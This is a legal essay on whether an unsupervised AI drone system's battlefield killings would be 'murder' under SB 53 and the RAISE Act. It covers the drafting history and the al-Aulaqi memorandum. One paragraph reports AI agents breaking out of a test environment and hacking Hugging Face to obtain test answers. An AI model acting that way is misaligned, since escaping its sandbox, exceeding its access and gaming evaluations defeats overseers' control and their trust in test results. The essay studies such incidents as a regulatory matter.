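# Lawful killing by AI in war and policing under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

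## What the laws say and what depends on a killing being a crime

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. Both require the companies that build these models to assess "catastrophic risks", publish how they manage them and report serious incidents to the state. One part of the definition of catastrophic risk, the crime-analog clause, covers an AI model's unsupervised conduct if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human committed it.

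A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has normally committed no crime. The text of SB 53 and the RAISE Act doesn't settle whether an AI system that kills enemy soldiers with nobody supervising it has done what would be "murder" if a human did it. The same question arises outside war, because police officers and people defending themselves also sometimes kill without committing murder.

Suppose a company trains a frontier model and sells access to it. An army at war uses the model to build a system that directs armed drones, and in a single attack the drones kill 60 enemy soldiers. Nobody approved the targets, watched the attack or stood ready to stop it. The system did what the army had set it to do, and a human soldier flying the same drones against the same targets would have complied with the rules of war. This case is hard even before considering whose army it was, who the dead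 were and whether the system made a mistake, each of which may change how the laws apply.

### The definition, element by element

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the article that the legislature had passed the year before. Summaries of RAISE that cite a threshold of 100 deaths, or crimes drawn from New York's whole penal law, describe the repealed version. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, found that RAISE and SB 53 now share one definition of catastrophic risk. The crime-analog clause is worded identically in the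 New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) and in the enacted text of SB 53 that the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the issue arises for a developer before anyone has died. The risk must also come from the frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, which is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, as the company in the example did when it sold the army access. The duties apply to that company because a frontier developer is whoever trained the model. An army that only uses the model does not have to report to the state. In New York, even an army that trained its own model would not be a developer, because the definition of "person"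 there covers only nongovernmental bodies.

The developer's activity must also materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The legislatures wrote "people" without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, so the deaths of 60 soldiers would meet the threshold. Two attacks that each killed 30 might not, depending on whether a court treated them as a single incident. A separate provision excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. That exclusion might apply if the army had used the model only to translate radio messages, but in the example the model directs the drones.

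The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and in doing so carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be one of the four crimes if a human had done it. If a person reviewed each strike and could refuse it, the example would probably fall outside the third category, though neither legislature defined meaningful oversight.

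Where a killing happens matters little under either law. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a model on sale to New York customers meets that condition wherever the drones are used. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply outside California.

Both definitions exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the army is the United States Army and the attack was lawful, nobody needs to decide whether it resembled murder, although the exclusion is evidence of what the drafters thought "murder" covered. For any other army, and for a state or city police force, the example satisfies every element except one, which is whether the conduct would be "murder" if a "human" had committed it. That human is unspecified and could be a private person, a soldier, or whoever was entitled to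 set the system to work.

### Murder and lawful killing

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into elements, the facts a prosecutor must prove. Section 187 of California's Penal Code, as it stands in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being, or a fetus, with malice aforethought." The prosecutor must therefore prove that the defendant killed someone, that the killing was unlawful, and that the defendant had the required mental state. That state, malice aforethought, covers an intention to kill and, in California, also a conscious disregard for human life. The crime-analog clause substitutes a hypothetical human for a drone system, so nobody has to prove the system's mental state. However, the clause does not specify what that human would have been thinking.

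Murder is an unlawful killing, so soldiers and police officers who kill lawfully do not commit it. A justification, such as self-defence, makes an otherwise criminal act lawful. An excuse, such as insanity, leaves the act wrong but spares the person from blame. Either can defeat a murder charge, but a justification is easier to apply to a machine. It depends largely on the circumstances of the act, such as whether someone was about to be killed and whether force was necessary, and one can ask much the same about a drone strike. An excuse depends on the condition of a particular person, and it is hard to see what condition the imagined human should have.

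The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including whom they may attack and what care they must take to spare civilians. A combatant is, roughly, a member of a party's armed forces other than a medic or chaplain, and has the right to take part in the fighting. Combatant immunity protects combatants from prosecution for acts of war that comply with the law of war. This is why an army holds captured enemy soldiers as prisoners of war and does not try them for fighting. A soldier who shoots prisoners can still be tried for it, and a civilian who takes up arms generally has no immunity.

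The crime-analog clause is harder to apply to immunity than to justification. It requires conduct that "would constitute the crime", which is strictly a separate question from whether a court could try anyone for it. If combatant immunity makes a killing lawful, then the 60 deaths are not murder. If it only shields the soldier from trial, one can argue that the crime took place but the courts cannot try it. Combatant immunity also belongs to people with a certain status, and a drone system is not a member of anyone's armed forces. Anyone who calls its killings lawful on this basis has to explain either why it should be treated like a soldier or why the position of the army behind it is what matters.

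### What a developer must do if the killing counts

Neither statute provides for prosecuting a model, or makes its developer guilty of murder or any other crime because the model killed someone. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and noted that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. The consequences are assessments, publications and reports, with fines for companies that fail to produce them.

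Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets or agrees to another schedule.

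If unsupervised killing in a lawful war counts as "murder" for this purpose, a large developer that sells to armies must treat it as a catastrophic risk, decide what level of capability would trigger concern, and publish at least a summary of what it found, though it may redact details to protect national security. If it doesn't count, the developer's framework can omit it, provided the system stays under control. The developer's own staff and lawyers will be the first to choose between these interpretations.

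The choice also affects what a developer may tell the public. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a company denied any such risk while knowing that a customer used its model for unsupervised strikes, the denial would be true on only one of the two views of "murder". Both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exemption would probably protect the company as long as the meaning of the murder clause is unsettled.

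After an attack, a developer may have to report it as a "critical safety incident". Both laws list four kinds, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A California developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the portal Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Both laws require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

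New York's reporting deadline is hard to apply to a killing in war. A developer might learn from the news that drones running on its model had killed 60 people, but not know who they were or what orders the army had given. It would have three days to report once it knew enough to reasonably believe that a human doing the same would have committed murder, and lawyers could argue at length about when that was. The report need only include the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether internal use of the model was involved. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws.

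Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden false statement, or not following its own framework. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while New York caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and a company would surely argue that the army in the example was responsible. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

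A developer can be accused of violating SB 53 without any claim that its model committed a crime. Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation under the law, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The complaint was about OpenAI's published commitments, so the group did not need to allege that the model had hurt anyone.

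In California, but not in New York, whistleblower protection can also depend on whether a killing is a crime. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". To be protected, an engineer who warned the attorney general about an unsupervised strike system would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was of this kind, or that the company had broken the statute. A retaliation suit could therefore require a court to interpret "murder", even if the state had brought no penalty action.

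California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. A Pentagon contract that forbade the company to disclose strikes might therefore override its duty to report one, whether or not the killing would have been a crime if a human had done it.

### Routes that do not depend on crime

Only the crime-analog clause of the definition depends on whether the conduct would have been criminal. Two of the categories of critical safety incident apply whether or not it would have been.

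| Route | What must happen | Harm required | Must the conduct be a crime if a human did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-analog clause | Unsupervised murder, assault, extortion or theft, if a human had done it | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| Cyberattack | An unsupervised cyberattack | Same | No |
| Evading control | The model evades its developer or user | Same | No |
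| Weapons assistance | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same | No |
| Loss of control (incident report only) | Loss of control of the model causes the harm | One death or bodily injury | No |
| Model weights (incident report only) | Someone gains access to the model's trained parameters, alters them or takes them, without authority | One death or bodily injury | No |

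If the army instead orders the drones home, and the system ignores the order and kills the same 60 enemy soldiers, each of them may still have been a lawful target. But the system has evaded its user's control, so if that risk was foreseeable and material, the deaths fall within the definition whether or not the killings were murder. The developer must also report them as a loss of control causing death, and a single death would have been enough to require a report. Similarly, if an enemy steals the model's weights and uses them to run its own drones, the developer must report any resulting death, even if the enemy's soldiers were entitled to fight.

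The cyberattack route also does not require a crime, because the comparison with a human criminal applies only to the four listed crimes. An unsupervised cyberattack on an enemy's power grid that killed 60 hospital patients would count whether or not the law of war allowed it. One could argue that "cyberattack", which neither statute defines, implies illegality, but nothing in the wording requires that reading.

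It is easier to bring a lawful killing by an AI system within these laws when the system disobeys its users than when it obeys them. This is a little odd, but the legislative findings in SB 53 help explain it. They list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, but not warfare. Lawmakers worried about loss of control had no reason to care whether an out-of-control system's target was lawful.

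The federal exclusion also applies unevenly. It is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but the incident category for loss of control does not use that term. On the wording alone, a developer would have to report a system that escaped the control of American forces and killed one person, even if the forces were acting lawfully. A conflicting federal contract might override that duty in California, and federal law might override it in either state.

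It is uncertain how far the loss-of-control routes reach. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out that three of the four incident categories require actual harm and that "loss of control" is hard to define. The Governor of California announced recommendations in November to expand incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these have not changed the statute.

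The Hugging Face breach fell outside three categories for lack of harm, but an attack that killed 60 people would not. The argument would instead be about control. In the original example, an army deliberately leaves a system to choose its own targets. The army has given up supervision, which meets one condition of the crime-analog clause, but the system has not evaded anyone, so the example is a poor fit for the alternatives to that clause. Unless the attack also involved a cyberattack, stolen weights or one of the listed weapons, the developer's duties depend on whether the 60 deaths would have been murder.

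## The drafting of the clause, 2024 to 2026: which human, which crimes, which state of mind

California legislators wrote the first version of the crime-analog clause for SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, the year before he introduced SB 53. They revised the clause several times between March and August, and legislators in New York and Illinois then borrowed from those versions. No version mentions soldiers, police officers or war, but the drafters kept changing which crimes counted, what state of mind the imagined human had and which criminal code applied. Each change affects how the clause treats a killing by an unsupervised AI on a battlefield.

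The early bills also attached heavier consequences to the clause. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's counterpart to catastrophic risk. The original RAISE Act contained a similar ban. A company that sold to armies would have needed to know whether killing enemy soldiers was a critical harm before it could sell the model to anyone. Today the answer affects only what the company must assess, publish and report.

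### SB 1047 in 2024

In March 2024 the clause covered almost any crime. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill applied to $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously did something that "would be criminal if done by a human". On June 5 the California Legislature amended the clause to require conduct that would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human "with the necessary mental state", and that caused bodily harm, theft of property or harm to property.

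Nearly every serious crime requires a particular state of mind, so a developer could have argued that a model, having no mind, never does anything that would be a crime. The amendment blocked that argument by adding an assumption that the required state of mind was present. But if that assumption can always be made, fatal accidents would count as murder. Suppose a model running a railway sets a signal wrongly and 60 passengers die. A human who set the same signal with the state of mind required for murder would be a murderer.

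Neither version would have covered the example of the 60 enemy soldiers. This part of the definition counted only damage of at least $500 million, so deaths alone were not enough, although sinking an expensive warship might have been. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and armies can already kill 60 people without AI. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) similarly pointed out that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot "that goes on a stabbing spree", because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife.

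The committee proposed amendments on June 18 that narrowed this exemption and added "mass casualties" as an alternative to property damage. They also replaced any violation of the Penal Code with "a serious or violent felony", but still assumed a human with the "requisite mental state". California keeps statutory lists of serious and violent felonies, mainly for sentencing repeat offenders. Both lists include murder and voluntary manslaughter but not involuntary manslaughter. The June 18 draft was the first under which the deaths of 60 soldiers could have been enough without property damage.

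The version that the California Legislature passed in August dropped the felony lists. It covered a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" whose conduct, if committed by a human, would be a Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This excluded offences that require no fault or only ordinary carelessness. Unlike the June drafts, however, it did not describe the imagined human's state of mind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

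The August text also included a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, so a developer could not have relied entirely on a killing being lawful. It had no federal exclusion, so the question of what counts as a crime would have arisen for the United States Army as well as for foreign forces.

### New York, SB 53 and Illinois

New York's legislature used almost the same formula in 2025. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence under the state's penal law. That law uses the term "criminal negligence" instead of "gross negligence", but defines it as a gross deviation from reasonable care, so the courts would probably have treated the two terms as equivalent. The bill also required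 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the 60 soldiers would not have been enough unless at least 40 other people were seriously injured.

In SB 53, California's legislature replaced the whole formula with a list: "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense". The list doesn't cite any code or mention the human's state of mind. The same definition contains the federal exclusion. The New York State Senate copied both the list and the exclusion when it rewrote RAISE in 2026.

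Two Illinois bills defined the relevant crimes differently. HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, covered crimes under the state's Criminal Code of 2012 that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered any criminal offence requiring intent, recklessness or mere negligence, without naming a code. SB 3444 also used its definition to limit developers' liability. A developer that had published the required safety documents would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If an unsupervised AI attack killed 100 soldiers, such a developer would have wanted the killing to count as a crime, because it would then have been protected from lawsuits.

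The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses SB 53's list of crimes word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes "fraud" among the crimes, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives only the four crimes on that list. Neither the enacted text nor the floor amendment of May 19 (*Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) mentions fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine may have been paraphrasing "theft by false pretense".

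Illinois did add an audit requirement that matters for the meaning of "murder". From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. If a company that sells to armies decides that battlefield killing is not a catastrophic risk, the auditor may have to judge whether the company was entitled to leave it out of the framework.

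| Version | Crimes that count | State of mind | Deaths or serious injuries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Any | Not mentioned | Not enough without $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047, June 5, 2024 | Any in California's Penal Code | Human has the "necessary" one | Not enough without $500 million in damage |
| SB 1047, June 18, 2024 (proposed) | Serious or violent felonies in the Penal Code | Human has the "requisite" one | "Mass casualties" |
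| SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | Penal Code crimes | Crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Mass casualties" |
| RAISE, 2025 (repealed) | Crimes in New York's penal law | Crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | 100 |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Crimes in Illinois's Criminal Code | Crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | More than 100 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Any | Crime requires intent, recklessness or negligence | 100 |
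| SB 53, RAISE (2026) and Illinois SB 315 | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Not mentioned | More than 50 |

### Manslaughter, assault and whose law applies

Most obviously, the shorter list omits manslaughter and negligent homicide. Suppose the army in the example had barely tested its system, and the drones mistook a wedding for an enemy camp and killed 60 guests. A human who made that mistake through gross carelessness would probably have committed manslaughter, and SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The current laws cover it only if it would amount to murder or one of the other three crimes on their list.

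Some of these killings may still count as assaults. All three legislatures used that word, but it describes a different crime in each state. In New York, injuring someone with a deadly weapon through criminal negligence is assault, which presumably covers carelessly killing someone with a missile. California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* (2001) that recklessness is not enough for assault, and that the attacker must know the facts that make the use of force likely. In Illinois, assault means putting someone in reasonable fear of a battery, so killing 60 people with a missile that none of them saw coming might not be assault.

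The definition of murder also varies by state. California requires malice aforethought, New York usually requires an intention to kill, and Illinois also treats a killing as murder if the killer knew that death or great bodily harm was strongly probable. Killing in the unreasonable belief that one was acting in self-defence is second-degree murder in Illinois but voluntary manslaughter in California.

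As long as SB 1047 referred to the Penal Code, readers knew which definitions to use. Without that reference, there are several candidates. The most natural is the law of the state that enacted the statute, and a California judge who sees "the crime of murder" in a California statute will probably turn to the Penal Code. This works less well in New York, where the penal law calls theft "larceny" and treats extortion as one form of it. New York's legislature evidently copied California's terms without adapting them. A court there might prefer a generic definition based on the crime's ordinary meaning across the country, as the US Supreme Court did for "burglary" in *Taylor v. United States* (1990), a case about a federal sentencing law.

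The comparison is harder when the death happens abroad. States normally prosecute a killing only if some part of the crime took place on their territory, so California usually could not prosecute a drone strike in another country, whoever carried it out. If the comparison included the location, foreign killings would usually not count, which is hard to reconcile with a law about catastrophes that doesn't say where they must happen. It makes more sense to ignore the location and consider the kind of act. One could also apply the law of the country where the people died, but a developer would then need advice on the murder law of every country where a customer might fight.

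The choice will usually not matter, since deliberately killing 60 people is murder almost everywhere unless something makes it lawful. It matters more when someone has to decide what can make the killing lawful. California's lists of justifiable homicides cover police officers and people defending themselves, among others, but do not mention soldiers in battle. A critic of the army could have relied on that omission under SB 1047. Because SB 53 refers to no code, it is easier to argue that "murder" has its general legal meaning, including whatever protection the law of war gives to soldiers. The legislature may not have intended this, since a list of four familiar crimes is also shorter and easier for companies to use.

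### What the imagined human was thinking

SB 53 and the RAISE Act omit SB 1047's assumption about the "necessary" mental state, so anyone applying the clause to a killing has to find a mental state elsewhere.

One way to establish intent is to infer it from conduct, as juries often do. Someone who follows a man, aims at him and fires can hardly deny wanting to hit him. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin recommend something similar for AI in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intention could let the people who use these programs avoid liability. They propose objective standards instead. The law can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can require reasonable care whatever the actor intended. Under the first standard,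 a system that identifies 60 soldiers and kills them with missiles has killed them intentionally.

In California, malice requires either an intention to kill unlawfully or conscious disregard for life, so it is easier to ascribe to software than the word suggests. Conscious disregard depends on what the killer knew, which a system's records might help show. If a system estimated a 70% chance that a building was full of civilians and fired anyway, one can ask whether a human who did the same with the same knowledge would have shown conscious disregard. This test treats the estimate as knowledge, so nobody has to decide whether the system was aware of anything.

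Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider a more ambitious approach in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which someone who intends an outcome monitors the situation and adjusts their behaviour to make that outcome more likely. A drone system that follows a moving target, corrects its aim and attacks again after a miss does this. One objection is that a heat-seeking missile also corrects its course, and nobody thinks a missile can have murderous intent. Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law should not punish AI, partly because doing so would require radical legal changes, and they prefer to adapt the laws that apply to people. But their reasons concern punishment, and under the crime-analog clause, ascribing an intention to a model leads only to paperwork for its developer, so a rough test may be good enough.

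A court could also borrow the state of mind of the people behind the system, as courts do when they attribute an employee's knowledge to a company. The officers who launched the drones wanted to kill enemy soldiers in the area, even if they had no particular 60 in mind. This works for the example, but it would defeat much of the clause's purpose, since the clause applies only when nobody is meaningfully supervising the model. If a model that an army used for moving supplies unexpectedly started killing people, there would be no human intent to kill for the court to borrow. Inferring intent from the conduct avoids this problem and fits the statutory words better, because the hypothetical human is supposed to have committed "the conduct".

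The choice of method does not affect the original example, because every method yields an intention to kill. The outcome depends on which human the legislatures meant.

### Three candidates for the human

The ordinary-person reading compares the model with a private individual who has no special legal status. Its best support is the text, because the legislatures wrote "a human" when they could have mentioned the user, as they did in the phrase "developer or user" elsewhere in the same definition. They attributed the model's conduct to that human, and being a soldier is a status acquired by joining an army rather than a form of conduct. The federal exclusion also supports this reading, because the legislatures had less reason to exclude the federal government's lawful activity if a soldier's lawful killing could never be "murder".

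The current definitions weaken that last argument. They also cover unsupervised cyberattacks, even when no crime is involved, so the exclusion is useful to federal agencies on any reading. The ordinary-person reading also has strange results outside war. If California's tax authority used a model to seize $1.1 billion in unpaid taxes from a company without anyone checking, this reading would treat the seizure as theft, because a private person who took the money would be a thief. The federal exclusion would not protect the tax authority, which is a state agency. It is hard to believe that the legislature wanted to classify tax collection as theft.

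The same-role reading compares the model with a human doing the same job, such as a soldier or a tax collector. The argument for it is that the clause changes only one fact, by supposing that the model's conduct "had been committed by a human". Everything else stays the same, including the war, the orders and the army that gave them, so a human who flew those drones on those orders would have been a soldier.

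But someone who is neither a soldier nor a contractor could also have flown the drones, so the reading has to assume that the human had enlisted. It also depends on how the job is described. If a private company operated the drones for the army, a human doing the same work might be a civilian contractor, who would generally not have combatant immunity. The legal answer could then change with the imaginary pilot's employer, even though the same missiles killed the same soldiers for the same army.

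*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, offers some indirect support for comparing an AI with a human in the same role. It argues that developers should design AI agents for government and other high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders, and it describes the danger as AI doing things that would be illegal if humans did them. A military system built on this principle should refuse to shoot prisoners. If its designers compared it with a private citizen, it might have to refuse to fight at all, and the principle would be useless to an army. However, the paper is a proposal for designing AI systems, not evidence of what the state legislatures meant.

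On the deployer reading, the test is what the person or body that set the model to work was legally entitled to do. People usually think about weapons this way, deciding whether an army could lawfully lay a landmine without comparing the mine with a human. The reading also fits Ayres and Balkin's view that the real parties in interest are the people and organizations that design, deploy and use AI programs. It gives a steadier answer in the contractor case, provided that the army rather than the company counts as the deployer.

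The text is a serious obstacle to the view that the deployer's rights settle the matter. An army is not "a human", and if that view were right, the legislatures could have left out the hypothetical human. The federal exclusion shows that they knew how to write a test based on the deployer, and it covers only the federal government. A court could easily infer that they did not mean to extend the same treatment to foreign armies or local police.

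Under the ordinary-person reading, the attack on the 60 enemy soldiers is murder. A private individual who sent armed drones against soldiers in someone else's war would have no combatant immunity, and could claim defence only if the soldiers were threatening someone. The developer would have to treat such attacks as a catastrophic risk and report this one as a critical safety incident. The attack is not murder under the same-role reading, because the human is a soldier who attacked lawful targets, or under the deployer reading, because the army was entitled to attack them. If the 60 had already surrendered, the attack would be murder under all three readings, because soldiers may not shoot prisoners and armies may not order them to.

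The disagreement matters less before an attack than after one. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to many customers can foresee that someone with no right to kill might use it to kill, and would have to assess that risk whichever reading it adopted. The choice of reading matters most for a model supplied only to armies, and for the report that may be due after the 60 soldiers are dead.

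Of the three, the same-role reading seems to fit best because the sentence changes only who acted, but the federal exclusion leaves real doubt about it. Even this reading helps the developer only if combatant immunity makes a soldier's killing lawful, rather than merely protecting the soldier from trial.

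## The al-Aulaqi memorandum of 2010: whether "murder" already leaves out lawful killing in war

In 2010 the US government had to decide whether its officials would be committing murder if they killed Anwar al-Aulaqi with a drone. Al-Aulaqi, also spelled al-Awlaki, was an American citizen in Yemen. According to the government, he was a leader of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, had taken part in a failed attack on the United States and was planning more attacks. Both the military and the CIA were considering killing him. A federal statute, section 1119 of title 18, makes it a crime for an American to kill another American in a foreign country.

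The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that neither agency would break this statute. It gave its reasons in a July 16 memorandum, *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010). A CIA drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011. The memorandum became public in June 2014, with many passages blacked out.

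The office argued that the killing would be lawful from the start, because "murder" does not include killings that the law justifies. This argument did not rely on combatant immunity, so the office avoided the question of whether immunity makes a killing lawful or only prevents a trial.

### Why a lawful killing is not murder

Section 1119 applies to any American who "kills or attempts to kill" another American abroad, and refers to the federal murder and manslaughter statutes only for the punishment. Read literally, it would cover a soldier who killed an American in battle abroad. In *United States v. White*, a woman accused of killing her two-year-old son in Okinawa argued that the statute was invalid because it punished justifiable killings too. The court answered that Congress had not meant to punish justifiable killings, and that the definitions of murder and manslaughter applied as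 well as the penalties. The office agreed with the court. Both definitions require an "unlawful killing", so section 1119 does too.

To define "unlawful", the office cited the California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Frye* (1992). Brian Frye had shot and killed his drug dealer and wounded the dealer's girlfriend. The trial judge told the jury that nobody disputed the acts were unlawful, and Frye complained that this had decided part of the case for them. The appeal court disagreed. It held that "unlawful" means only that the killing had no excuse or justification, and Frye had not claimed one. The court added in a footnote that killing an enemy in wartime under "valid public authority" would not be unlawful.

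The public authority justification covers acts that the law authorizes officials to carry out. Without it, a police officer who locks up a suspect would be a kidnapper. Wittes (2014), in *The Al-Aulaqi OLC Memo*, explained the memorandum by comparing the planned attack with a police officer's lawful shooting of a suspect, which nobody charges as murder.

The office admitted that courts had said little about this justification, since prosecutors rarely charge officials for doing their jobs. It relied instead on criminal law treatises and on the absurd results that would follow without the justification. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court gave an example of such a result: applying a speed limit to the driver of a fire engine on the way to a fire. But the Court held in that case that a ban on wiretapping did apply to federal agents. Legislatures sometimes pass criminal laws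 to restrain officials, and the office accepted that one has to examine each statute separately.

Legal authority to act also does not always include authority to kill. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures, allows officials to use deadly force on the basis of public authority only if the law expressly authorizes the force, a narrower justification such as defence of others covers it, or the killing occurs "in the lawful conduct of war". The last condition protects a soldier who kills an enemy fighter in battle but not one who kills a prisoner. Minnesota's Supreme Court had made the same distinction in 1868.

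Finally, the office asked whether Congress had wanted section 1119 to be stricter than ordinary murder law. Congress passed the statute in response to the murder of an American teacher in South Korea. The main suspect, another American, had returned to the United States, where prosecutors had no jurisdiction over the killing. The 1994 statute closed that gap, and the office found no sign that Congress had been thinking about war.

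### The military, the CIA and the critics

The office still had to show that this attack would be lawful conduct of war. For an attack by the military, it relied on several points together. Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and al-Aulaqi's group was either part of al-Qaeda or fighting alongside it. The office considered the attack part of the existing armed conflict even though Yemen was far from the main fighting. The military had also undertaken to follow the law of war. It would accept a surrender, and the officer launching the missile would have to abort the strike if it would cause disproportionate civilian deaths.

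An attack covered by the crime-analog clause has no such officer, because the clause applies only when nobody is meaningfully supervising the model. The justification might still hold, because the office said the facts before it were sufficient without deciding which were necessary. But a developer could not cite the memorandum as approval for an attack that no human could have stopped.

Because al-Aulaqi was an American citizen, the office also considered his constitutional rights. It concluded that they did not prevent the attack if he posed a "continued and imminent" threat and capture was infeasible. Armies do not normally have to satisfy these two conditions before firing at enemy troops.

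The CIA's position was harder to defend because its officers are not members of the armed forces. The office accepted that they would have no combatant immunity, so a foreign country could prosecute them under its own law, but concluded that they would not be committing murder under American law. It reasoned that a killing that otherwise complies with the law of war does not violate that law merely because the killer lacks immunity, and it saw no evidence that Congress wanted to forbid the CIA from making an attack that the military was allowed to make.

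On this view, a killing can be justified even if the killer has no immunity. That would help anyone arguing that an AI system's attack was justified, because an army can have legal authority for what its drones do.

Before the memorandum was written, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in the Opinio Juris post *Let's Call Killing al-Awlaki What It Is — Murder* (2010) that a lawful combatant could kill al-Aulaqi on a battlefield, but that a CIA officer who did so would normally be guilty of "legal murder". Heller later wrote that, according to people with inside knowledge, his post had led the office to rewrite its analysis substantially.

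In his reply to the published memorandum, *Let’s Call Killing al-Awlaki What It Still Is — Murder* (Opinio Juris, 2014), Heller found the office's reading of section 1119 convincing and was prepared to accept that the military could use the public authority justification, but he objected that the CIA could not. Congress's 2001 resolution was for the use of "United States Armed Forces", and most of the authorities the office cited were about soldiers. The office cited only *Frye* and a treatise by Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce to show that the justification might extend further. This support is even weaker than it looks, because the California court in *Frye* had relied on the same page of that treatise.

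Heller and another law professor, Robert Chesney, then argued about where else the CIA might have got its authority. Chesney (2014), in *CIA Drone Strikes and the Public Authority Justification*, agreed that CIA officials needed a proper basis in American law to use that justification. Heller, in Opinio Juris' *Why Title 50 Does Not Provide the CIA with a Public Authority Justification* (2014), denied that the statute on covert action supplied one. Neither disputed that a properly authorized killing in war falls outside "murder".

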